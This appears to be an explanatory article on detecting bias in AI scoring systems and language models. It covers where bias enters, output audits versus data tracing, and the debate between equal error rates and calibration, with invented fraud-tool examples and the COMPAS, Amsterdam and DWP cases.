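# Detecting bias in AI systems: conflicting definitions, and measuring outputs versus tracing training data

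## What counts as bias, and the two places to look for it

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic departure of a system's results from some standard, most often fair treatment of groups defined by a characteristic such as race, sex or age. The question of bias arises for two kinds of system. Scoring systems use facts about a person to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, that police will arrest a defendant again, or that a benefit claim is fraudulent. Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use such scores to decide whom to lend to, detain, treat or investigate. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in response to what a user types, and people use them for tasks as different as sifting job applications and drafting emails.

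People who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is biased, because they hold it to different standards. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use the word in an older, neutral sense, in which bias is deviation from any standard. In their example, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of American speech and language pathologists. Both figures are biased relative to the share of women in the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what a fair distribution of jobs would look like and how people came to hold these jobs, neither of which can be determined from the percentages.

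Statisticians use the word more narrowly, to mean error that leans one way, as distinct from random error, which evens out over many cases. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out this definition but adds that it does not capture all the risks. Statistical bias and unfairness can each occur without the other. A fraud score that runs ten points too high for everybody is statistically biased, yet it may put no group at a disadvantage. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) considers an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results showing 5% women would have been accurate, but people could still object that they reinforce a stereotype. Danks and London go further, suggesting that a developer might deliberately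 train a system on data that misdescribe the present population, so that its decisions do not prolong an unjust state of affairs.

### From data to decision

Developers of a scoring system collect records about people, choose an outcome to predict, train a model to predict it, set a cut-off score and give the tool to staff. Bias can enter at any of these steps. Suresh and Guttag separated the steps because they found the usual explanation, "biased data", too broad to help anyone fix a particular fault.

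Amsterdam tried to automate part of its welfare checks with a model that would pick out the applications that deserved investigation, a job its caseworkers did by hand. The city gave journalists its code and documents and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what the journalists found.

At the collection stage, records can leave some people out or include too few of them. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image-recognition systems, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A system trained on it did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. Suresh and Guttag point out that faithful sampling does not remove the problem entirely, since a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply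 only 5% of the examples. In Amsterdam, the records overrepresented cases labelled "investigation worthy". More than half of the past investigations used to train the city's model carried that label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of all beneficiaries.

Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. A model can only learn from the outcome recorded in its data, which may differ from what its users want to know. For example, a judge wants to know about crimes, but police records contain arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call the systematic part of this mismatch label bias and show how it misleads. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, one of them lives where police patrol heavily, and neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour. The person in the heavily policed area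 has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. A model that learns from arrests and takes neighbourhood into account will still rate that person as the higher risk, which is correct for future arrests but wrong for future crime.

In medicine, this error affected millions of American patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019) analysed a widely used program that selected people for extra care by predicting their health costs. Because unequal access to care makes cost an unreliable measure of illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In Amsterdam, the recorded outcome was a caseworker's opinion that an application merited investigation, a label the city admitted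 was open to subjective interpretation.

Training itself can add bias. A single model applies one rule to everyone, which serves people badly if the same measurement means different things in different groups. For example, levels of HbA1c, the blood marker doctors use to monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex. Leaving group membership out of the inputs only partly helps. None of the 15 inputs to Amsterdam's model named a protected characteristic, but its designers knew that some could act as proxies for one. Testing may then miss the bias. Dark-skinned women appeared in 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets for facial analysis, so a product could fail badly on them and still score well overall.

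The finished model gives each application a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for investigation. Amsterdam sent every application above 0.56 to an investigator. Lowering the threshold catches more wrongdoing but also flags more people who have done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports concluded that 0.56 was probably too low for live use, as one would expect, since the model had learned from files in which most cases were suspect.

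Bias can also first appear once the system is in use. Staff may use a score for something other than its intended purpose, as when courts let predictions of reoffending influence the length of a sentence. Decisions also affect later records. If an employer watches one group of workers more closely, it will find more mistakes in that group and see reason to watch it more closely still. In Amsterdam, the city's first model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens, so the city reweighted the training data until most of that gap closed. In the live pilot of 2023, the gap returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city shelved the model that November, and Lighthouse Reports could not say for certain why the direction had changed.

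A remedy for bias that enters at one step may do nothing for bias that enters at another. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds pictures of women to her data, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model seldom rates women as suitable job candidates also adds more women to his data, but his model doesn't improve. It learned from human assessors' ratings, and the added records came with the same kind of ratings.

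### A fraud tool and two groups

An invented example illustrates the measures of error. A welfare office uses a tool to screen claims from two groups of 1,000 people and sends each flagged claim to an investigator. The office later learns whether each claim was fraudulent, including those the tool did not flag. The fraud rates are unrealistically high to keep the numbers round.

Group A:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
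|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Group B:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call a table of this kind a confusion matrix. Four measures come straight out of it.

| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
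|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group whose claims are fraudulent | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the tool flags | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Of the honest people, the share that the tool flags | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| False negative rate | Of the fraudulent people, the share that the tool misses | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |

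People report false positives as a share of several different totals. The 40 honest people flagged in group B are 5% of the group's honest members, 4% of the whole group and 20% of those flagged. Amsterdam judged its model by the share of the whole group, and using a different total could have changed the verdict.

In these 2,000 claims, an honest person in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as an honest person in group B, and the tool flags group A two and a half times as often overall. But in both groups, the tool misses one in five fraudsters, and four in five flagged claims are fraudulent. Whether the tool is biased depends on which of these measures should count, and each has defenders.

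The pattern is realistic. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model was 2.27 times as likely to flag a non-UK national as a UK national in the year to March 2025. Staff refused flagged requests from both groups at nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 0.97 that was statistically indistinguishable from equality. Together, the two ratios imply that non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to have a request flagged that staff later approved.

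DWP saw minimal concern of discrimination in its overall results, but the nationality figures were among its reasons for retraining the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also looked into whether the model discriminated against certain nationalities. After discussing the fairness assessment with DWP, the IMA was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reported that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage, and the IMA took no further action. The results can still show a 2.27-fold gap when nationality is not among the inputs. DWP has since moved on to testing another AI model, which would select existing Universal Credit claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*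 (2026) reported in November.

### Looking at outputs and looking at data

An output audit measures bias in a system's decisions or answers without examining how developers trained it. The tables above show the kind of data it uses, and DWP's assessment is a real example. The auditor needs the decisions, some record of who belongs to which group and, for error rates, the recorded outcome. Any of these can be missing. Too few of the claimants whom the model flagged had answered DWP's optional equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could check. Misses are even harder to count because nobody normally investigates a claim that the tool lets through. To find them, DWP also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests. An output audit can measure a gap between groups, but the cause may lie in any of the steps before the decision.

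Data tracing searches the training data for the source of a bias, either by inspecting the records or by estimating which examples caused a given behaviour. For the invented fraud tool, a tracer would pull the old case files and ask how the office came to record 500 frauds in group A and 200 in group B. If inspectors had checked group A more often or more harshly, part of the difference in base rates would come from the checking, and no table built on those records could reveal it. The usual obstacle is getting access to the data. In the UK government's register of algorithms, the entry for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* says that the model learned from past outcomes of advance requests, but the development data's description, quantity and representativeness are withheld. Outsiders can therefore argue over the published ratios but cannot trace them to a source.

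### Why language models are harder to judge

Both approaches assume a system with one job. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that large language models (LLMs) break this assumption, and that no general-purpose model can therefore be fair in the strict sense developed for scoring systems. A fraud tool only has to flag a claim or not. A language model may assess a CV, polish an email and explain how to roast coffee within the same hour, so there is no single decision to count and often no recorded outcome to check it against. There is also no definite population over which to equalise anything, because a body of text is not a list of people. Hiding group membership from the model isn't possible either. The paper gives the example of a sentence about a woman who found travelling in South America easy because of her Portuguese upbringing, which loses its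 point if an editor removes her origin.

Their argument is conceptual, as they acknowledge, and it allows narrower judgements. An employer that uses a language model only to shortlist applicants can compute selection rates just as the welfare office does, but it cannot assume that the result holds for other uses. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) compared five language models on five sets of prompts and found that the fairness risks varied more with the prompts than with the model.

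The training data is hard to examine, partly because of its size. Developers assemble it from web crawls, books, code and social media, and usually do not publish its composition in detail, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through its training. Social biases appeared very early in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from the bulk of its text, and their overall level stayed stable through the later phases that shape how it responds to users. This suggests that the biases come from the pre-training text, but timing alone cannot identify the documents responsible.

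## The view that mistakes should fall equally on every group

Every scoring system makes mistakes. The definition called equal error rates requires the system to have the same false positive rate in every group, and the same false negative rate. Its defenders start with the person who is wrongly flagged, such as an honest claimant who goes through the time and worry of a fraud investigation despite having done nothing to cause it. Some honest people will be investigated if the office is to catch any fraud at all. Defenders of equal error rates hold that every honest person should run the same risk of this, whatever their group.

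In the invented welfare office, the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but that is little comfort to an honest claimant in group A. Fraudsters are equally likely to escape in either group, so the difference affects only honest claimants. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, a philosophy paper that ultimately rejects the requirement of equal error rates, explains it with the idea that people who behave the same way should, on balance, get the same treatment from an algorithm.

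### The COMPAS dispute

This view became widely known through COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool from the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. The questions cover matters such as past arrests, housing, drug use and offending among friends and family, but not race. Courts in many American states have used the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

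In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the tool was biased against Black people. ProPublica described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed at the pretrial stage. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 random cases found an error rate of 3.75%.

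COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high as a flag, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in those scores. The recorded outcome was a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. For the 7,214 defendants with enough follow-up, the reporters compared flags with arrests. Their counts for Black and white defendants give these rates:

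| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (rearrested) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Flags that proved correct | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been flagged. Among those who were rearrested, white people were far more likely to have been rated low risk. The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, leaving out medium scores. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

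Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, since a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool cannot in general meet both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's when base rates differ. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files. This inflates the base rates in the table but has little effect on the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not.

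Using a statistical model, ProPublica had also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records, age and sex. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to infer parts of the secret COMPAS formula from public data. Its findings contradict some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains, and suggest that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. This criticism doesn't affect the gap in false positives, because measuring that gap requires only defendants' scores and later arrests.

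### How to equalise the rates

Five months after ProPublica's story, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the definition its usual mathematical form. They called it equalised odds. Writing P(flag | honest, A) for the chance of a flag among honest members of group A, it requires that:

P(flag | honest, A) = P(flag | honest, B)

P(flag | fraudulent, A) = P(flag | fraudulent, B)

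They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. In the fraud example, the good outcome is honesty, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates across groups. A tool that made no mistakes would meet both definitions, even if the groups had different base rates.

A developer can satisfy either one without retraining the model, by changing how scores turn into decisions. Each threshold gives a group two rates: the share of honest people flagged and the share of fraudsters caught. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the two rates for every threshold gives that group's ROC curve. For equal opportunity, the office picks a false positive rate, say 10%, and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. The two thresholds will usually differ.

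Equalised odds is harder to achieve because both rates must match across the groups, and the groups' curves may not cross at a usable point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. The office sets two thresholds for a group, flags everyone above the upper one and nobody below the lower one, and draws lots for those in between. This puts the group at a point beneath its own curve, which the other group may also be able to reach.

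A lottery works even if the office has only flags and no scores. Suppose the office randomly cancels 4% of group B's flags and randomly flags 16% of the group's other claims. On average, it then catches 154 of the 160 frauds it caught before and 6 of the 40 it missed, so the total is still 160. It flags 38 of the 40 honest people it flagged before and 122 of the other 760, so that total rises from 40 to 160. Group B's false positive rate rises from 5% to 20%, matching group A's, and its false negative rate stays at 20%.

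So the office has achieved equality by investigating 120 more honest people, without catching any more fraud. To bring group A's rate down to 5% the same way, it would have to discard three-quarters of that group's flags, including correct ones. Using the underlying scores, or better ones, might do less damage.

Equalising error rates also changes how often the tool flags each group. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved that the gap in selection rates then equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here the base rates differ by 30 percentage points and the multiplier is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the selection rates, now 50% and 32%, differ by 18 points. The adjusted tool understates the recorded difference between the groups, which is a fault if the records are right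 but may be a merit if they exaggerate the difference.

Hardt and colleagues accept that equalised odds means classifying everyone as poorly as the hardest group to predict, but they see an advantage in giving lenders a reason to predict better. A bank with a single threshold loses little by predicting badly for a small minority. Under equalised odds those bad predictions cost it money, and it can pay for better data, which applicants cannot do. They estimated the cost to lenders using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but it made getting a loan much harder for Black people who would have repaid than for others who would have repaid. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit and equalised odds kept 80.2%.

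Hardt and colleagues did not offer their definition as proof of fairness or unfairness. One lender's score might draw partly on the language an applicant speaks at home, which indicates race but does not otherwise help predict repayment. Another lender's score might use only income, which differs by race and directly affects repayment. Only the first looks like racial profiling. Hardt and colleagues constructed a pair of cases like these in which the scores, outcomes and group memberships have exactly the same statistics, so an output audit limited to those three things cannot distinguish the lenders.

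### Hellman's argument from the balance of mistakes

Every tool makes mistakes, but the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the balance between false positives and false negatives to explain why unequal error rates might count as unfair treatment. Airport security searches many harmless travellers so as to miss almost no terrorists. Criminal courts prefer the opposite balance, following William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Each balance reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is.

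A society can express that judgement as a required level of confidence, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, or as an acceptable ratio of mistakes. A court that demanded less proof to convict Black defendants would plainly be discriminating, and Hellman argues that applying a different ratio to them would be discrimination too. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but half the false negative rate for white defendants. On its face, using COMPAS meant treating the wrongful detention of a Black person as less serious than that of a white person.

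Hellman warns that this appearance is misleading. Blackstone's ratio is meant for people against whom the evidence is equally strong. If police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, one would hope courts released far more than ten for every person they wrongly convicted. A group's error rates combine results for people with strong and weak evidence against them, so unequal ratios do not show that the tool applied unequal standards. She treats unequal ratios as a sign that something may be wrong and a reason to spend money finding out whether it is.

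### One rule, unequal rates

Her caution responds to Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose the tool in the fraud example estimates everyone's risk correctly. In group A, 500 people have an 80% risk of fraud and 500 have a 20% risk. In group B, 200 have an 80% risk and 800 have a 5% risk. The office flags everyone above 50%, whatever their group. On average, this produces the results given earlier, with false positive rates of 20% for group A and 5% for group B. Group A's rate is higher because it has more people in the high-risk band, and so more false positives, and fewer honest people to divide them by.

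Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether the office holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, near the threshold. An error rate also includes people far from the threshold, so it can change even if the office treats everyone as it did before. If the office began screening another 500 members of group A who were obviously honest, the group's false positive rate would halve to 10%, but the office would still investigate the same 100 honest people.

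Equalising the rates can also do harm. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone whose risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then be to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold requires this order.) Some white defendants would be detained only to equalise the rates. Black communities would suffer more crime if the additional Black defendants released mostly harmed people in their own community.

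The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that the definition requires the same adjustment even when being flagged benefits the person. If courts paid high-risk defendants instead of detaining them, equal false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for paying Black defendants than white defendants.

Defenders can reply that the fraud example assumed the risk estimates were correct. If police are quicker to arrest Black offenders than white ones, a single threshold for the risk of arrest sets different thresholds for the risk of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that this is a serious problem and suggest predicting arrests for violence, which researchers believe are less distorted. But faulty records also distort the error rates, because a "false positive" in ProPublica's data is only a person with no recorded new arrest. The defenders'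 reply supports Hellman's use of the gap as a warning, but it doesn't show that moving the thresholds until the gap closes would make anything fairer.

Hellman's other concern applies even if the records are accurate. Suppose people who left school early reoffend more often, and many Black defendants left early because their schools were bad. A correct risk score then turns a past injustice into a reason for detention, which she calls compounding injustice. She also doesn't think that less crime in Black neighbourhoods would make up for unfairness to Black defendants. Similarly, an exam that unfairly marked down well-prepared men would still be unfair to them, even if less-prepared men who never sat it then faced weaker competition for jobs.

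Another question is who should bear the burden when the tool lacks information. The 100 honest people flagged in group A have a "risk" of 80% only because the tool cannot distinguish them from 400 fraudsters. A single threshold leaves the burden on them, whereas Hardt and colleagues want to shift it to the office. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that this would reliably encourage better prediction. In the Broward data, risk estimates ranked Black defendants about as accurately as white ones, yet the false positive rates were far apart. The gap closed when the researchers discarded information about Black defendants until their scores were barely better than chance. This would not satisfy full equalised odds, however, because such poor scores would also miss many more Black reoffenders.

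The objection is right that unequal error rates are not unfair treatment in themselves, because a gap can arise when the office applies one sensible rule to accurate scores. But the gap still means that innocent people in one group run a higher risk than those in another, and an office that knows this has to decide whether the benefits of its tool justify it.

### Where the definition fits

Equal error rates make most sense for decisions that punish or burden people, such as detention and fraud investigations. A wrong flag does the most harm in these cases, so the false positive rate matters most. For loans, the mistake that hurts applicants is refusing someone who would have repaid, so equal opportunity fits better. The original argument doesn't apply to Long's cash payment, because the wrongly flagged person benefits.

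A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed, according to a later, expanded version of the critique by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues. Hellman instead favours making the tool more accurate and its mistakes less harmful. If a high score brought a defendant help instead of jail, a higher false positive rate among Black defendants would matter much less.

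The false positive rate is also hardest to measure in detention decisions, because no one can learn what a jailed defendant would have done if free. A welfare office can investigate a flagged claim to learn whether the flag was correct, and it can check a random sample of the rest, as DWP does.

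## The view that a score should mean the same for every group

Calibration requires a risk score to mean the same thing in every group. Among people given a score of 70%, for example, 70% should go on to have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to. A judge can then read the score the same way for every defendant. Error rates are little help to a judge deciding what to believe about a defendant, because they measure how often the tool is wrong about people whose later behaviour is already known.

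In Broward County, the same COMPAS score meant a lower risk for women than for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would detain some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for men and women. Its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016, reasoning that greater accuracy benefits defendants too.

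Some judges reportedly discount women's scores. If scores meant different things for Black and white defendants, judges would have a similar reason to consider race when reading them. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, finds one idea behind most arguments of this kind and calls it the Same Meaning picture. According to this idea, a calibrated score gives the same information about members of different groups, so a judge who treats equal scores equally is not treating anyone differently because of their group.

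### Scores and flags

In the fraud example, scores are calibrated within groups if, for every score r that the tool gives:

P(fraud | score = r, A) = P(fraud | score = r, B) = r

Predictive parity is the matching requirement for a yes-or-no flag:

P(fraud | flag, A) = P(fraud | flag, B)

The invented welfare office's tool has predictive parity, since 80% of its flags are correct in both groups, but its clearances are less reliable in group A. Of the claims it doesn't flag, 400 of 500 are honest in group A (80%) and 760 of 800 in group B (95%). An unflagged claim is therefore four times as likely to be fraudulent if it comes from group A (20% versus 5%).

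If the office had only the flags, the tool would not be calibrated, because "not flagged" means a 20% chance of fraud in group A and a 5% chance in group B. But if the flags come from the risk estimates used earlier, which were 80% or 20% in group A and 80% or 5% in group B, the underlying scores are calibrated. The office lost information when it reduced three scores to two labels.

Calibrated scores can also produce flags that break predictive parity. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50 people. The tool flags 42 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 18 in the second, 10 of them correctly. The scores are calibrated if flagged people get 95% in the first group and 56% in the second, and everyone else correctly gets zero. But someone who sees only the flag will trust it too much in the second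 group.

Many researchers use a weaker version of calibration that drops the final "= r" and only requires each score to correspond to the same rate of the outcome in every group. This version suits COMPAS, whose scores of 1 to 10 are not probabilities, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* notes that the tool satisfies it by race. But the weaker version allows some very bad scores. Suppose the office printed 70% on the files of the 500 people in group A whose risk is 20%. The scores would still pass because nobody in group B has a score of 70% to compare with, yet the average score in group A would be 75% when only half the group is fraudulent. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a score equal to one minus the true risk would also pass, even though it ranks everyone backwards.

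The philosopher Benjamin Eva argued in 2022 that the weaker version is not enough for fairness. He proposed adding base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The mislabelled files do not meet this condition, because the averages differ by 55 percentage points and the base rates by 30. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that full calibration guarantees base rate tracking, because the average score in a calibrated group always equals its base rate. With the correct scores, group A averages 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% and group B averages 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, so the averages also differ by 30 points.

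### Northpointe's reply to ProPublica

Northpointe's researchers argued in a July 2016 reply that false positive and false negative rates were flawed measures of fairness, and that the proper test was whether COMPAS's predictions came true equally often for both races. ProPublica's own counts largely support them. Flags were correct about four percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Low-risk ratings were correct for 990 of 1,522 Black defendants (65.0%) and 1,139 of 1,600 white defendants (71.2%). Both gaps are much smaller than the gaps of about 20 points in the error rates. Northpointe also reported that COMPAS was about equally good at ranking defendants of each race by risk.

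Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) found that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at about the same rate, and *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) reached the same conclusion. COMPAS therefore worked roughly as its makers said when defendants were compared by race, but not when they were compared by sex.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates, the measure ProPublica used, depend on people far from the threshold. The same objection applies to predictive parity, the measure Northpointe prefers. At a given threshold, flags tend to be correct more often in a group with a higher base rate, so their reliability can differ between groups even when the groups face the same standard. Calibration largely avoids this problem because it compares people with the same score.

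Hellman accepts that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group, but she sees this as a guide to what a judge should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what a judge does.

### Hedden's coins

The most influential philosophical argument for giving calibration special status comes from Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden describes a plainly fair prediction and checks which of eleven proposed statistical requirements of fairness it breaks. If a perfectly fair prediction can break a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.

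Suppose everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes into one of two rooms, also at random. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and the label is not a proxy for the room because both were assigned by chance. No other method could be expected to predict better.

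Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, so 10 of the 20 people in each room are "heads people".

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of heads people | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
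| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that prove correct | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that prove correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The two columns differ in every row, so every criterion in the table fails. Only calibration within groups is met, because each score matches the share of people with that score who get heads. For example, 9 of the 12 people with a score of 0.75 get heads, as do 6 of the 10 with a score of 0.6. The columns differ because room A's coins are more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The base rates are the same, so they cannot be the cause.

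Predictive parity also fails, so the argument counts against Northpointe's measure as well as ProPublica's. Hedden allows that a gap in any of these measures may still be evidence of unfairness.

One might object that a guess about a coin harms nobody and so cannot be unfair. Hedden replies that anyone who says this has accepted his point that the prediction is fair. He adds that even if people won or lost money based on the predictions about them, nobody would be worse off because of their room.

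The coin case gives no reason to reject calibration, but it does not show that fairness requires it. Hedden's brief argument for the requirement is that if calibration failed, the same score would stand for different probabilities depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He suggests that fairness may support only the weaker version of calibration, and that the "= r" is added for accuracy.

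Calibration can also conflict with the popular idea that a tool should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B have a 30% chance. A tool can then give calibrated scores only by using the room. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration. Wisconsin sets that rule aside when it scores men and women separately.

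### The critics

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's example uses the wrong kind of prediction. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release a defendant a thousand times, so it has to estimate the risk from what similar people did. They argue that judging people by others' behaviour conflicts with their right to be treated as individuals, and that such predictions may therefore have to meet extra conditions, such as equal error rates. Hedden's case would not count against this, because showing that one kind of prediction can be fair without meeting those conditions does not show that another kind can.

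This limits Hedden's conclusion more than it refutes it. He also describes a version in which the scores come from any calibrated algorithm and predict real behaviour, such as loan defaults. People still go into rooms at random, and error rates can still differ without unfairness to either room. This version covers predictions based on other people's records, but not groups such as races, which have a history of oppression and affect the characteristics the algorithm uses. Viganò and colleagues are right that error rates might matter for such groups, but they have not shown that fairness requires equal error rates.

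Hu's criticism is aimed at calibration itself. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them can be wrong for others. In her example, eight equally large groups of people all have a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. These are their actual chances:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
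| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, because each row averages 80%. It is not calibrated by sex, since the men average 92.5% and the women 67.5%. Emily is white, female and 20. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if the judge classes her by race or by age alone, 67.5% by sex alone, and 70% by all three. Philosophers have no agreed solution to the problem of which figure to use, which they call the reference class problem. Calibration by race cannot guarantee that Emily's score of 8 means the same as a Black man's 8 unless race is the only thing that matters.

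Testing more groups helps, and computer scientists have developed multicalibration, which requires calibration across a large collection of overlapping groups. But only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, because the people any other predictor gets wrong could themselves be counted as a group. A defender could make the weaker claim that scores mean the same on average for each race, but Hu thinks this is little comfort to the individual.

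Hu is right that a judge cannot use calibration by race to work out what one person's score means. But there is still a practical case for checking calibration. COMPAS overstated risk for women as a group, and judges could correct for that without first solving the reference class problem. Hu accepts that her argument may not persuade people who use calibration to look for other kinds of unfairness.

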